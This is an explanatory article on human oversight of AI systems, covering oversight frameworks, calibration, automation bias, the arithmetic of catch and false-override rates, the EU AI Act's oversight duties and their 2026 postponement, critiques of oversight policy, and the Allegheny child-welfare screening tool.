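# Human oversight of AI systems: what it requires and how well people catch model errors

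## What human oversight of an AI system is and how it can fail

Human oversight of an AI system is the assigned work of monitoring the system and intervening to reduce the harm it may cause. A radiologist who checks a computer's reading of a scan is an overseer, as is a caseworker who can set aside a risk score, or a programmer who approves the commands that an AI agent (a system that plans and takes actions with tools) proposes to run. Engineers and psychologists studied the supervision of automated industrial plants and aircraft long before modern AI. The European Union now legally requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk.

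Human oversight is meant to make the use of an AI system safer by having a person catch the system's mistakes. But people often miss mistakes, and even someone who catches many may make the results worse overall by changing outputs that were right. Whether oversight helps depends on what the overseer can see and change. It also depends on how often they correct wrong outputs and how often they spoil right ones, and someone has to measure both rates.

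### The Dagstuhl definition

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims at "sufficiently mitigating risks" when an AI system performs a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when their professional judgment, a fixed criterion or the law calls for it. This framework came out of a week-long meeting at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in the summer of 2025, where computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers met to work out what "human oversight" should mean.

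"Deliberate" means that an organisation has to give somebody the role and train them for it, so a colleague who happens to spot an error is not an overseer. "Sufficiently" reflects the fact that some risk will remain. The definition also measures effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so a person's presence alone does not make oversight effective. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces privacy law within the EU's own institutions, similarly argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person does not by itself improve decisions and should not serve to deflect blame for them.

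Gaube and colleagues illustrate their framework with a tool that checks head CT scans for bleeding. The tool gives a probability of bleeding, marks the suspect region and moves worrying scans up the worklist. A radiologist reads the images and signs the report.

Oversight of such a tool can have three aims, each more demanding than the one before. Handover means that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, the radiologist reads a scan unaided if it never reaches the AI server or if the patient moved and blurred it. Error detection is harder because there is no obvious sign that something is wrong. The tool may report a bleed, and the radiologist has to recognise that it is a harmless calcification. Synergy means that the person and the tool together do better than either would alone. This takes appropriate reliance, which means following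 the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A radiologist who distrusted every alert would detect plenty of errors but still fall short of synergy, because they would also distrust the correct alerts.

The framework also divides oversight into layers. In real-time oversight, the reporting radiologist deals with one patient at a time and can ignore or override the tool's output. Some faults can't be seen in single cases. If the tool misses slightly more bleeds on one model of scanner, each miss looks like an isolated error. In systemic oversight, senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers look for such patterns by examining pooled data, weekly or monthly, for shifts in alert rates or clusters of overrides. They can have the tool retrained, restrict its use or suspend it. In compliance oversight, regulators and compliance officers compare the tool's use and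 performance with what the rules and contracts allow, and can order retraining or withdraw certification.

These layers describe roles, and one person can fill several of them. A radiologist may use the tool, correct it and report a recurring fault to the safety team in the same afternoon. Such reports matter because pooled data can miss faults. Gaube and colleagues warn that logs can be incomplete and that averages can hide clinically important errors.

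### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve or decide before an AI output takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg drew this distinction at the Dagstuhl seminar that Langer, Dachselt and colleagues summarise in *Challenges of Human Oversight*.

In practice, in-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If a person in the loop doesn't sign a report, the tool's mistake does no harm, though the patient waits. With a person on the loop, the system keeps running unless they intervene, so they have to notice trouble in time. An in-the-loop overseer instead gets a stream of requests and is constantly tempted to approve them unread.

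Some sources use these terms more loosely. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), applies the term to any system that includes human feedback or intervention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the loose usage to the mixing of three traditions. In aviation, the human in the loop prevents unintended harm; in debates on autonomous weapons, the human authorises an attack; and in machine learning, the human supplies feedback for training.

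The stricter arrangement is hard to maintain with AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends approval checkpoints matched to an action's risk and reversibility, combined with monitoring and review in batches. The checkpoint must come before an irreversible step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks only afterward has notified the person without giving them control over that step.

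### Viewing, exploring and adjusting

A person's place in the loop determines when they may act, but not whether they can act well. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power (the means to change the system or its effects), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. An exhausted overseer lacks self-control, and one who does not care about the job lacks fitting intentions. Causal power and epistemic access depend heavily on the system and the organisation around it, and in practice they amount to three powers.

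An overseer must be able to see a system's outputs and the grounds for them. For the head-CT tool, that means seeing the probability, the marked region, the original images and the patient's history. The images and history matter most because the probability and marked region can mislead. Gaube and colleagues list misleading highlights and badly calibrated confidence scores among the ways oversight technology fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue more generally that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if the person can "independently see into the loop".

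An overseer must also be able to explore how the system behaves on other inputs, because a single output, however well explained, cannot show whether an error is part of a pattern. A radiologist who suspects that calcifications cause the tool to make errors needs to run old scans with calcifications through it and check the results. Case-replay tools, simulations and sandboxes (closed test environments) allow this kind of testing.

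In a workshop study, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in computer science and psychology to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred other approaches, such as learning the system's strengths and weaknesses to find points it had wrongly awarded. The study involved only four small groups and recorded how the work felt to them, so it supports this kind of exploration but doesn't measure how much it helps.

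The remaining power is to adjust the system. At the least, the overseer can override an output or stop the process. Behaviour adjustment goes further and changes how the system acts from then on, for example by moving a threshold, editing a rule or steering a model's internal features. Viewing without adjusting achieves little, as the UK exams regulator Ofqual found in 2020. It used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Formal authority may not be enough either. The EDPS notes that operators hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right.

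### Three meanings of "calibrate"

Writers on oversight use "calibrate" for three different things, and it is easy to take evidence about one as evidence about another.

Confidence calibration is how closely the probabilities a model states match how often it is right. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) explains it with weather forecasts. When a well-calibrated model gives an 80% chance of rain, it should rain on about 80% of the days with that forecast. If it rains on only 70% of the days given a 90% chance, the model is overconfident. Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting larger groups more heavily.

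A model's stated confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not help an overseer decide which answers to check. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every answer has zero calibration error, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore separates calibration from discrimination, a model's ability to give higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones.

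Accuracy does not guarantee calibration either. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 200 multiple-choice questions and required a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and stating 25% each time earns 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models did worse, some of them despite reasonable accuracy. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but an overseer still needs to check a model's stated confidence against its track record before relying on it.

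Engineers also say "recalibrating" when they mean adjusting a system's behaviour. Gaube and colleagues, for example, list interventions that "recalibrate, redesign, or retrain" an AI system. If a hospital lowers the head-CT tool's alert threshold from a probability of 50% to 30%, the tool will miss fewer bleeds and raise more false alarms, but the accuracy of its probability estimates will not change.

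Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a system to the system's actual capabilities. John Lee and Katrina See proposed this in research on automation, and *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) applies their model to chatbot errors. *CRiDiT* (2026) subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust, and treats a large positive gap as over-trust and a large negative one as under-trust. However, trust is a state of mind, and the patient's safety depends on what the person does. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow the AI's predictions. Such a count is of little use unless it separates cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong.

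Making a model's confidence more accurate does not necessarily make people trust it more. Nizri and colleagues showed rain forecasts to 150 online workers, 30 for each of five forecasting methods, and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibrating the model cut its expected calibration error from about 0.089 to 0.008, but the workers' reported trust did not differ noticeably between methods. Their decisions followed the forecasts significantly more closely only when the researchers also adjusted the calibrated probabilities to offset people's tendency to misjudge very high and very low chances. The participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions, so doctors may respond differently.

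### Automation bias and Bainbridge's ironies

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People are more prone to it when they see the machine's answer before forming a view, because they tend to stay close to that answer. Heavy workloads also encourage quick approval, and operators faced with specialised data may feel unqualified to object. The EDPS cites a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS argues that a system meant to support decisions can end up making them in such cases.

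Frequent agreement does not prove bias, though. If the Durham tool was usually right, officers who relied on it appropriately would also have agreed with it most of the time. How people respond when the machine is wrong is better evidence of whether they are biased.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered industrial plants and aircraft in which automatic controls did the routine work. She argued that designers who think people are unreliable try to remove them, but leave them the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. Their remaining jobs are to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and people are badly placed to do either.

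Taking manual control of an automated plant requires skill, which fades without use, and an understanding of what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator called in by an alarm has to act at once. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than average despite a lack of practice.

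Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also considered monitoring "an impossible task" in principle, because the organisation installed the computer to do the job better than the operator and then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well.

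Mitchell and colleagues think that the argument also applies to AI agents, and that prolonged use erodes the skills needed for oversight. Their position paper draws partly on developers' accounts of their own experience, so it gives reason for concern but doesn't establish how quickly those skills decline. The half-hour limit concerns people who wait for rare events, so it applies less well to a radiologist who reads every scan. Bainbridge's difficulty of principle is harder to escape, but it is less serious when the overseer has evidence that the machine lacked, such as a patient's symptoms or a later scan.

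One popular plan for agents, included in the Singapore Consensus, would let developers relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. But Bainbridge observed that operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. An agent's good record is therefore also a reason to expect less from the approvals that remain. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

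### When a check removes errors and when it adds them

Some simple arithmetic shows what is at stake. Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. Let c be the catch rate, the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and let f be the false-override rate, the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly changes. Assume that every caught error is put right. The overseer then misses a share e(1−c) of all outputs and spoils a share (1−e)f, so the final error rate is

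e(1−c) + (1−e)f.

Take an overseer who catches half of all errors and wrongly changes 5% of correct outputs. For every 1,000 outputs, the results at two system error rates are:

| System error rate | Errors before review | Errors missed | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 (9.5%) |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 49 | 59 (5.9%) |

The same overseer slightly lowers the error rate in one case and nearly triples it in the other. The check lowers the error rate only if ec is greater than (1−e)f, which with these values of c and f requires a system error rate above about 9.1%. Better detection alone would not make the check useful for the more accurate system, because an overseer who caught every error but still spoiled 5% of correct outputs would raise the error rate from 2% to 4.9%. With c at 50%, f would have to fall below about 1% for the check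 to lower that system's error rate.

The formula gives all errors equal weight, but the Dagstuhl definition also takes the severity of harm into account. A missed haemorrhage is far worse than an unnecessary second look. At a system error rate of 2%, this overseer prevents 10 errors and creates 49, so the check still reduces total harm if the average prevented error would have done more than 4.9 times as much damage as the average false override. The assumption that every caught error is corrected is also optimistic, because an overseer may recognise a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one.

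An organisation also cannot choose the catch rate c and the false-override rate f separately. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which an overseer gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to justify intervening. Telling overseers to be more suspicious leads them to intervene on weaker evidence, which tends to raise both rates. Raising c without raising f requires better cues or more skill in reading them. Automation bias lowers both rates. At the extreme, an overseer who approves everything has c and f of zero and leaves the error rate unchanged.

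For the same reason, the number of overrides is poor evidence that oversight works. With a system error rate of 10%, the overseer in the table changes 9.5% of outputs and leaves a final error rate of 9.5%. An overseer who caught 95% of the errors and never spoiled a correct output would also change 9.5% of outputs, but would leave a final error rate of 0.5%. To tell these overseers apart, someone has to establish which outputs were wrong. Researchers must do the same whenever they measure a catch rate, for instance among people who approve a coding agent's actions.

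## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024, legally requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that EU product-safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Others are high-risk because organisations use them in sensitive fields like recruitment, education or migration. The European Commission expected 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025).

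The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which builds or sells the system, and the deployer, which uses it. It requires oversight to be effective but does not set a minimum share of errors that people must catch or a limit on how often they may override correct outputs. What counts as effective therefore depends largely on how companies, standards bodies and courts interpret the Act.

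### What the provider must build

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Providers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

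For example, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recruitment tool. The software extracts information from CVs and the job description, turns it into lists of numbers, scores how well each applicant matches the job, and ranks the applicants. Human recruiters review the resulting shortlist and make the final decision.

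Suppose a company receives 500 applications for an accounting job and the tool shortlists 20. A built-in measure might be a screen that shows each score beside the original CV. A measure for the deployer might be an instruction to read a random sample of the rejected applications. A foreseeable misuse is that recruiters never open low-scoring CVs. No published standard yet settles how much oversight is enough, so these examples and the ones below are only plausible ways to comply.

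Article 14 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Overseers have to understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies. The recruitment tool's provider could publish error rates for different kinds of CV and warn that the tool often misreads two-column layouts or foreign qualifications. To monitor the tool, overseers would also need aggregate figures, such as the share of CVs it failed to read and the share of each group of applicants it shortlisted.

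Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The simplest measure would be a warning on the login screen. A stronger one would ask recruiters to rate a CV before they see the AI system's score.

The provider must help overseers interpret the output correctly. If the tool scores an applicant 80 out of 100 for how closely the CV resembles the job description, the score does not mean the applicant has an 80% chance of doing the job well. The provider should explain this difference on the screen, and could also show which parts of the CV raised or lowered the score.

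Overseers must be free to decide against using the system in a particular case, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. A recruiter who sees only the 20 shortlisted applicants can turn any of them down but can't reverse the tool's rejection of the other 480. To meet the requirement, the tool would have to keep the rejected applications accessible, let the recruiter move people onto the shortlist, and hold back rejection letters until the recruiter has had a chance to review those applications.

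The last item is the power to intervene or halt the system in a safe state, through a "stop" button or something similar. For the recruitment tool, a safe state could mean that scoring and automatic letters stop while every application stays on file for a person to read.

A human on the loop could satisfy all five of these items if the risks allow it, because none of them requires a person to approve each output.

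### The two-person check for biometric identification

Article 14 requires a human in the loop for remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by their face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

A study led by David Dobolyi of the University of Colorado Boulder, published in February 2026, bears on whether two people are enough. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports that the researchers gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face-recognition test and compared human judgments of facial similarity with those of six commercial and open-source systems. People's ability varied widely, and the highest scorers tended to judge similarity as the algorithms did. Dobolyi observed that an average person may be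 no better than a given model. Agreement between people and algorithms also sometimes depended on whether the faces were Black or white, and this effect varied by system.

A hypothetical example shows why reviewers' ability matters. Suppose that each of two reviewers rejects 70% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, 91% of false matches (1 − 0.3²) and 19% of true ones (1 − 0.9²) will be rejected by at least one reviewer. Adding the second reviewer therefore catches more false matches but also rejects more true ones. That may be a good trade when a false match could lead to the arrest of an innocent person. But a single reviewer who rejected 95% of false matches and 10% of true ones would do better than the pair on both measures.

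The second reviewer also adds less if the same lookalikes fool both people, and nothing if they make identical mistakes. Choosing two excellent reviewers may not remove this problem. Strong recognisers might agree with the algorithms because both are usually right, or because the same pairs of faces are hard for both, and measuring agreement cannot show which explanation is correct. The study did not measure how often people caught the systems' errors or test pairs of reviewers, but it does support interpreting "necessary competence" as something to test. Dobolyi said that an organisation needs a measure of how good a person is at the task, just as it does for an AI model.

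The check also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although mistaken identity can be especially damaging in these areas. Article 26 still forbids police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on after-the-event biometric identification.

### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the accounting job, that could mean a recruiter who knows what the work involves, has practised on examples of the tool's known mistakes, and can restore a rejected applicant without permission from the manager who bought the tool.

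Support includes time. At two minutes each, reading all 480 rejected applications would take 16 hours, which would defeat much of the tool's purpose. Reading a random sample of 60 would take two hours and could still reveal a common fault. If the employer allowed only ten minutes, the appointed overseer could not oversee the tool properly. The Act does not set these figures because it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

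Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and make sure any input data they control is relevant and representative. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend it and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months in most cases. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. Under a separate duty, deployers must inform people affected by AI-assisted decisions, including job applicants.

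Many recruitment tools could contain a language model built by another company. Punzi and colleagues point out that the provider of the finished tool remains responsible for compliance but may be unable to get the technical details it needs from the model's developer. The employer may then struggle to oversee the tool meaningfully. The Act requires the provider and the developer to agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access, and a 2026 amendment made breaches of that duty subject to fines.

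### What changed in 2026 and when the duties apply

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, including recruitment. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, left the wording of both articles alone but postponed them. The European Union set these new dates:

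| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components covered by the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Standards matter because a company that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

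Many existing systems will remain exempt for longer, because the Act will cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The date that counts for every unit of a given type and model is the date the first one went on the market. If a provider sells the first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, private employers can go on buying and using it without these duties. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

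The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still sets the stricter requirement that overseers be competent and trained. The Commission can limit how Article 14 applies to some products where sectoral law already gives equivalent protection, and it must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

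Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave the EU more time. Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, but someone who wanted stronger oversight could also call the changes cosmetic, because the delay has not clarified the duty.

### Who is responsible for automation bias, and how to prove it

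Automation bias is the only psychological bias that appears in the Act. Legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias, and the Act's drafting history does not explain why lawmakers chose this one.

They argue that the Act is wrong to place the duty on providers, or at least to place it on providers alone. Article 14 requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. Its causes include tiredness, workload, training, task complexity, screen design and whether anyone holds the overseer accountable. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but only the deployer can decide how long a recruiter has to deal with 500 applications.

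Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read the two articles together. They reason that if overseers need competence, training and support, and lawmakers thought automation bias important enough to mention, then deployers should also have to make overseers aware of it, as far as deployers control its causes. They call this interpretation plausible, but it is not certain because Article 26 does not mention the bias.

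Laux and Ruschemeier also reject the view that a provider could comply just by displaying a notice. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so in their view someone has to check whether a measure works. But a strict duty to prevent automation bias could lead a provider worried about fines to make its tool express doubt about all its results. Recruiters would then override more of them, including correct ones, which would harm the employer and the applicants even though the provider appeared to comply. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias alone may reflect a preference for human autonomy, even if that means accepting some human error. They would prefer a rule that covers all relevant biases, including algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

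Proving a breach would be difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely shows bias, because careful recruiters also make mistakes. Psychologists usually establish automation bias through experiments with many decisions, but re-enacting a company's oversight process for a court would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only viable method for now. A psychologist could examine the training materials, the information on the screen and the time stamps in the logs. If a recruiter confirmed 200 rejections at three seconds each, the logs would be strong evidence of inattention, though they would not show which rejections were wrong.

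The correct answer may be in dispute. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example in which a provider treats a recruitment tool as fair if it selects every group at a rate at least 80% of the most successful group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails the provider's test. Yet inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer might reasonably judge that the process was fair. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such statistics, and the overseer has to follow the law rather than the provider's threshold. If the provider, the employer and a court can each define a fair result differently, it is hard to show that automation bias led the recruiter away from the correct one.

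Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards should refer to the current state of research on how people interact with AI. Companies would then have to update their safeguards as the evidence changed. The best option would be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect lawmakers to find that too costly to require everywhere. A checklist verified by psychologists would be cheaper. Such a checklist could draw on evidence like the experiments with recruiters described in the next section.

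Complying with the AI Act does not guarantee compliance with the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the automated score was decisive, even though a person formally made the final decision. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a decision can count as automated under the GDPR even when the provider and deployer have met their oversight duties under the AI Act. An employer whose recruiter almost always follows the system's ranking could therefore be exposed to liability under the GDPR.

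### Green's case against human oversight policies

Laux and Ruschemeier want to make the duty of oversight work better. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that governments should stop relying on human oversight as their main protection. Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance, and manuals and court cases about risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare.

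Green sorts the policies into three approaches according to how much they require of the human. The least demanding approach, found in 20 of the 41 documents, restricts decisions made "solely" by automated means. The GDPR is the best-known example. More demanding policies include Canada's, which requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems, and Washington State's, which allows certain uses of facial recognition only if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review".

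These policies appeal to governments that want the consistency of an algorithm but also want officials to respond to individual circumstances. Green finds two flaws in them. The great majority of the research Green reviewed found that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. As a result, the policies also legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms, because a government can adopt one and point to the human reviewer as the safeguard.

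Green calls the result a false sense of security, and thinks it also shifts blame. Suppose an agency buys an inaccurate risk score and tells its caseworkers to use their own judgment. When a family suffers from a bad decision, the vendor can say the score was only advice, and the agency can say the caseworker made the final decision. The caseworker takes the blame, despite having had no part in choosing the tool and little chance of spotting its errors.

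Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the central safeguard for government use of algorithms. Green does not want governments to ban algorithms or let them decide alone. In the first stage, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm should play any part in the decision. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the task or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a human reviewer. The agency would also need evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the proposed form of oversight works. In the second stage, the agency would publish the justification, and could adopt the algorithm only after democratic public review and approval.

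### Oversight as one layer among several

A natural reply to Green is that the AI Act does not rely on human oversight alone. It also requires risk management, good training data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 14 is aimed especially at the risks that remain after those measures. If testing has already removed most of the recruitment tool's errors, a recruiter who catches only some of the rest may still be useful, provided they change few correct results to wrong ones. On this view, Green shows that a human reviewer is a poor sole safeguard, but not that the reviewer adds nothing.

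This reply describes the Act's structure correctly, but it holds only if the other layers stay in place when a company adds a reviewer. Under one of the Act's exemptions, a system in a sensitive field can avoid being classed as high-risk if it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review" and poses no significant risk. The provider makes this judgment, and no authority has to check it in advance. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too heavily on a system that is only meant to support them. If they do, the promise of human review would help to remove the layers meant to make up for its weakness, which is the false comfort that Green describes. The Omnibus kept a duty to register these systems and to document the provider's reasoning, but simplified the registration.

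Another reply is that Green's definition of oversight covers only a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a prediction or decision. It leaves out the analyst who finds a pattern in months of logs and the deployer who suspends a system under Article 26. Evidence that people struggle with individual decisions is little guide to how well they do those jobs. A stop button can also be useful when a failure is obvious, even if the person who presses it would miss subtler errors.

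Someone could also accept Green's evidence and conclude that oversight needs better design. Reviewers might do better with more time, clearer information and practice on known errors. Green would still let an agency use human oversight if it had evidence that the oversight worked. The remaining disagreement is largely about who must produce that evidence and when. Green would require the agency to produce it before adopting the algorithm. The AI Act requires effective oversight and documentation from the start, but it does not expressly require a trial that measures how many errors the overseers catch.

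Green's burden of proof is the safer rule when a mistake could cause someone to lose their liberty or their children. Public approval is harder to extend beyond government, because a private employer has no electorate to consult about its recruitment software. Its value also depends on the quality of the review. Citizens and councillors can judge whether an algorithm should have a role in child welfare, but they would need expert help to judge its error rates, and a hurried approval could be as falsely reassuring as an inattentive reviewer. The written justification is easier to extend, because any employer could measure catch rates and false-override rates in a trial before relying on its recruiters to correct the tool.

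## Caseworkers and recruiters who review a computer's recommendation

Child-welfare agencies can't easily test whether staff catch a computer's errors, because they would have to show staff wrong advice about real children. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, created such a test by accident. The county's child-abuse hotline gives its staff a computed risk score for each report, and some of the scores were wrong in the tool's first year. Staff followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones. People did worse in controlled experiments on bail, hiring, lending and school marks, and the differences between the studies suggest when a reviewer can correct a computer's recommendation.

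### What the Allegheny score predicts and who sees it

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to the hotline, a call screener either "screens in" the report, which sends an investigator to the family, or screens it out. The law requires an investigation for some allegations, including bodily injury and sexual abuse. Screeners decide the rest, and since August 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score to consider.

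The first version of the tool combined two statistical models (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). One estimated the probability that the authorities would place the child outside the home after an investigation, and the other the probability that somebody would report the child again. Both used county records on everyone connected with the report, including past welfare involvement, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. The tool converted each probability to a score from 1 to 20, each covering a twentieth of cases, and displayed the highest score any child in the report received from either model.

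The score therefore forecasts what the child-welfare system will do, which is not the same as whether a parent has hurt a child. A removal depends on the decisions of caseworkers and judges as well as on the parents' conduct. However, Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years.

Besides the score, screeners had the caller's account and access to the county's records, which hold hundreds of items on a family. The tool did not explain the score or show the inputs behind it. If the placement model gave any child a score of 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". A screener could still screen it out, but only with a supervisor's approval, so disagreeing with a high score took more effort than disagreeing with a low one.

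### How a fault tested the screeners

The error came from live database queries that wrongly returned zeros for some inputs. The model could therefore score a family with a long history of reports as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores from the correct inputs and found that most matched or came close to the scores screeners had been shown. They analysed 11,802 reports, after excluding those that had no score or left the screener no choice.

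Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent on almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and around 30% of the others. Screeners who relied on the score alone would have sent both groups to investigation at the same rate, so the difference must come from something else they knew. Reports that deserved the mandatory label went to investigation at about the same rate whatever score the screen displayed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

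Screeners were less successful at catching scores that were too high. They and their supervisors screened in 57% of the reports that carried the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66% of all reports that carried it. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparably clear sign that screeners recognised an inflated score.

These figures resemble a catch rate and a false-override rate, but the recalculated score is only what the model was meant to output, not the right decision about the report. A report that displayed 18 but should have scored 17 may still deserve an investigation. A screener may also have good reason to drop a report correctly scored 19, for instance because an investigator visited the family last month.

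The investigations provide a partial check. In the 11–15 band, the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), investigators never see the score, so a wrong score could not have influenced them directly. But nobody investigated the reports that screeners dropped, so the data cannot show how many children in danger the screeners missed.

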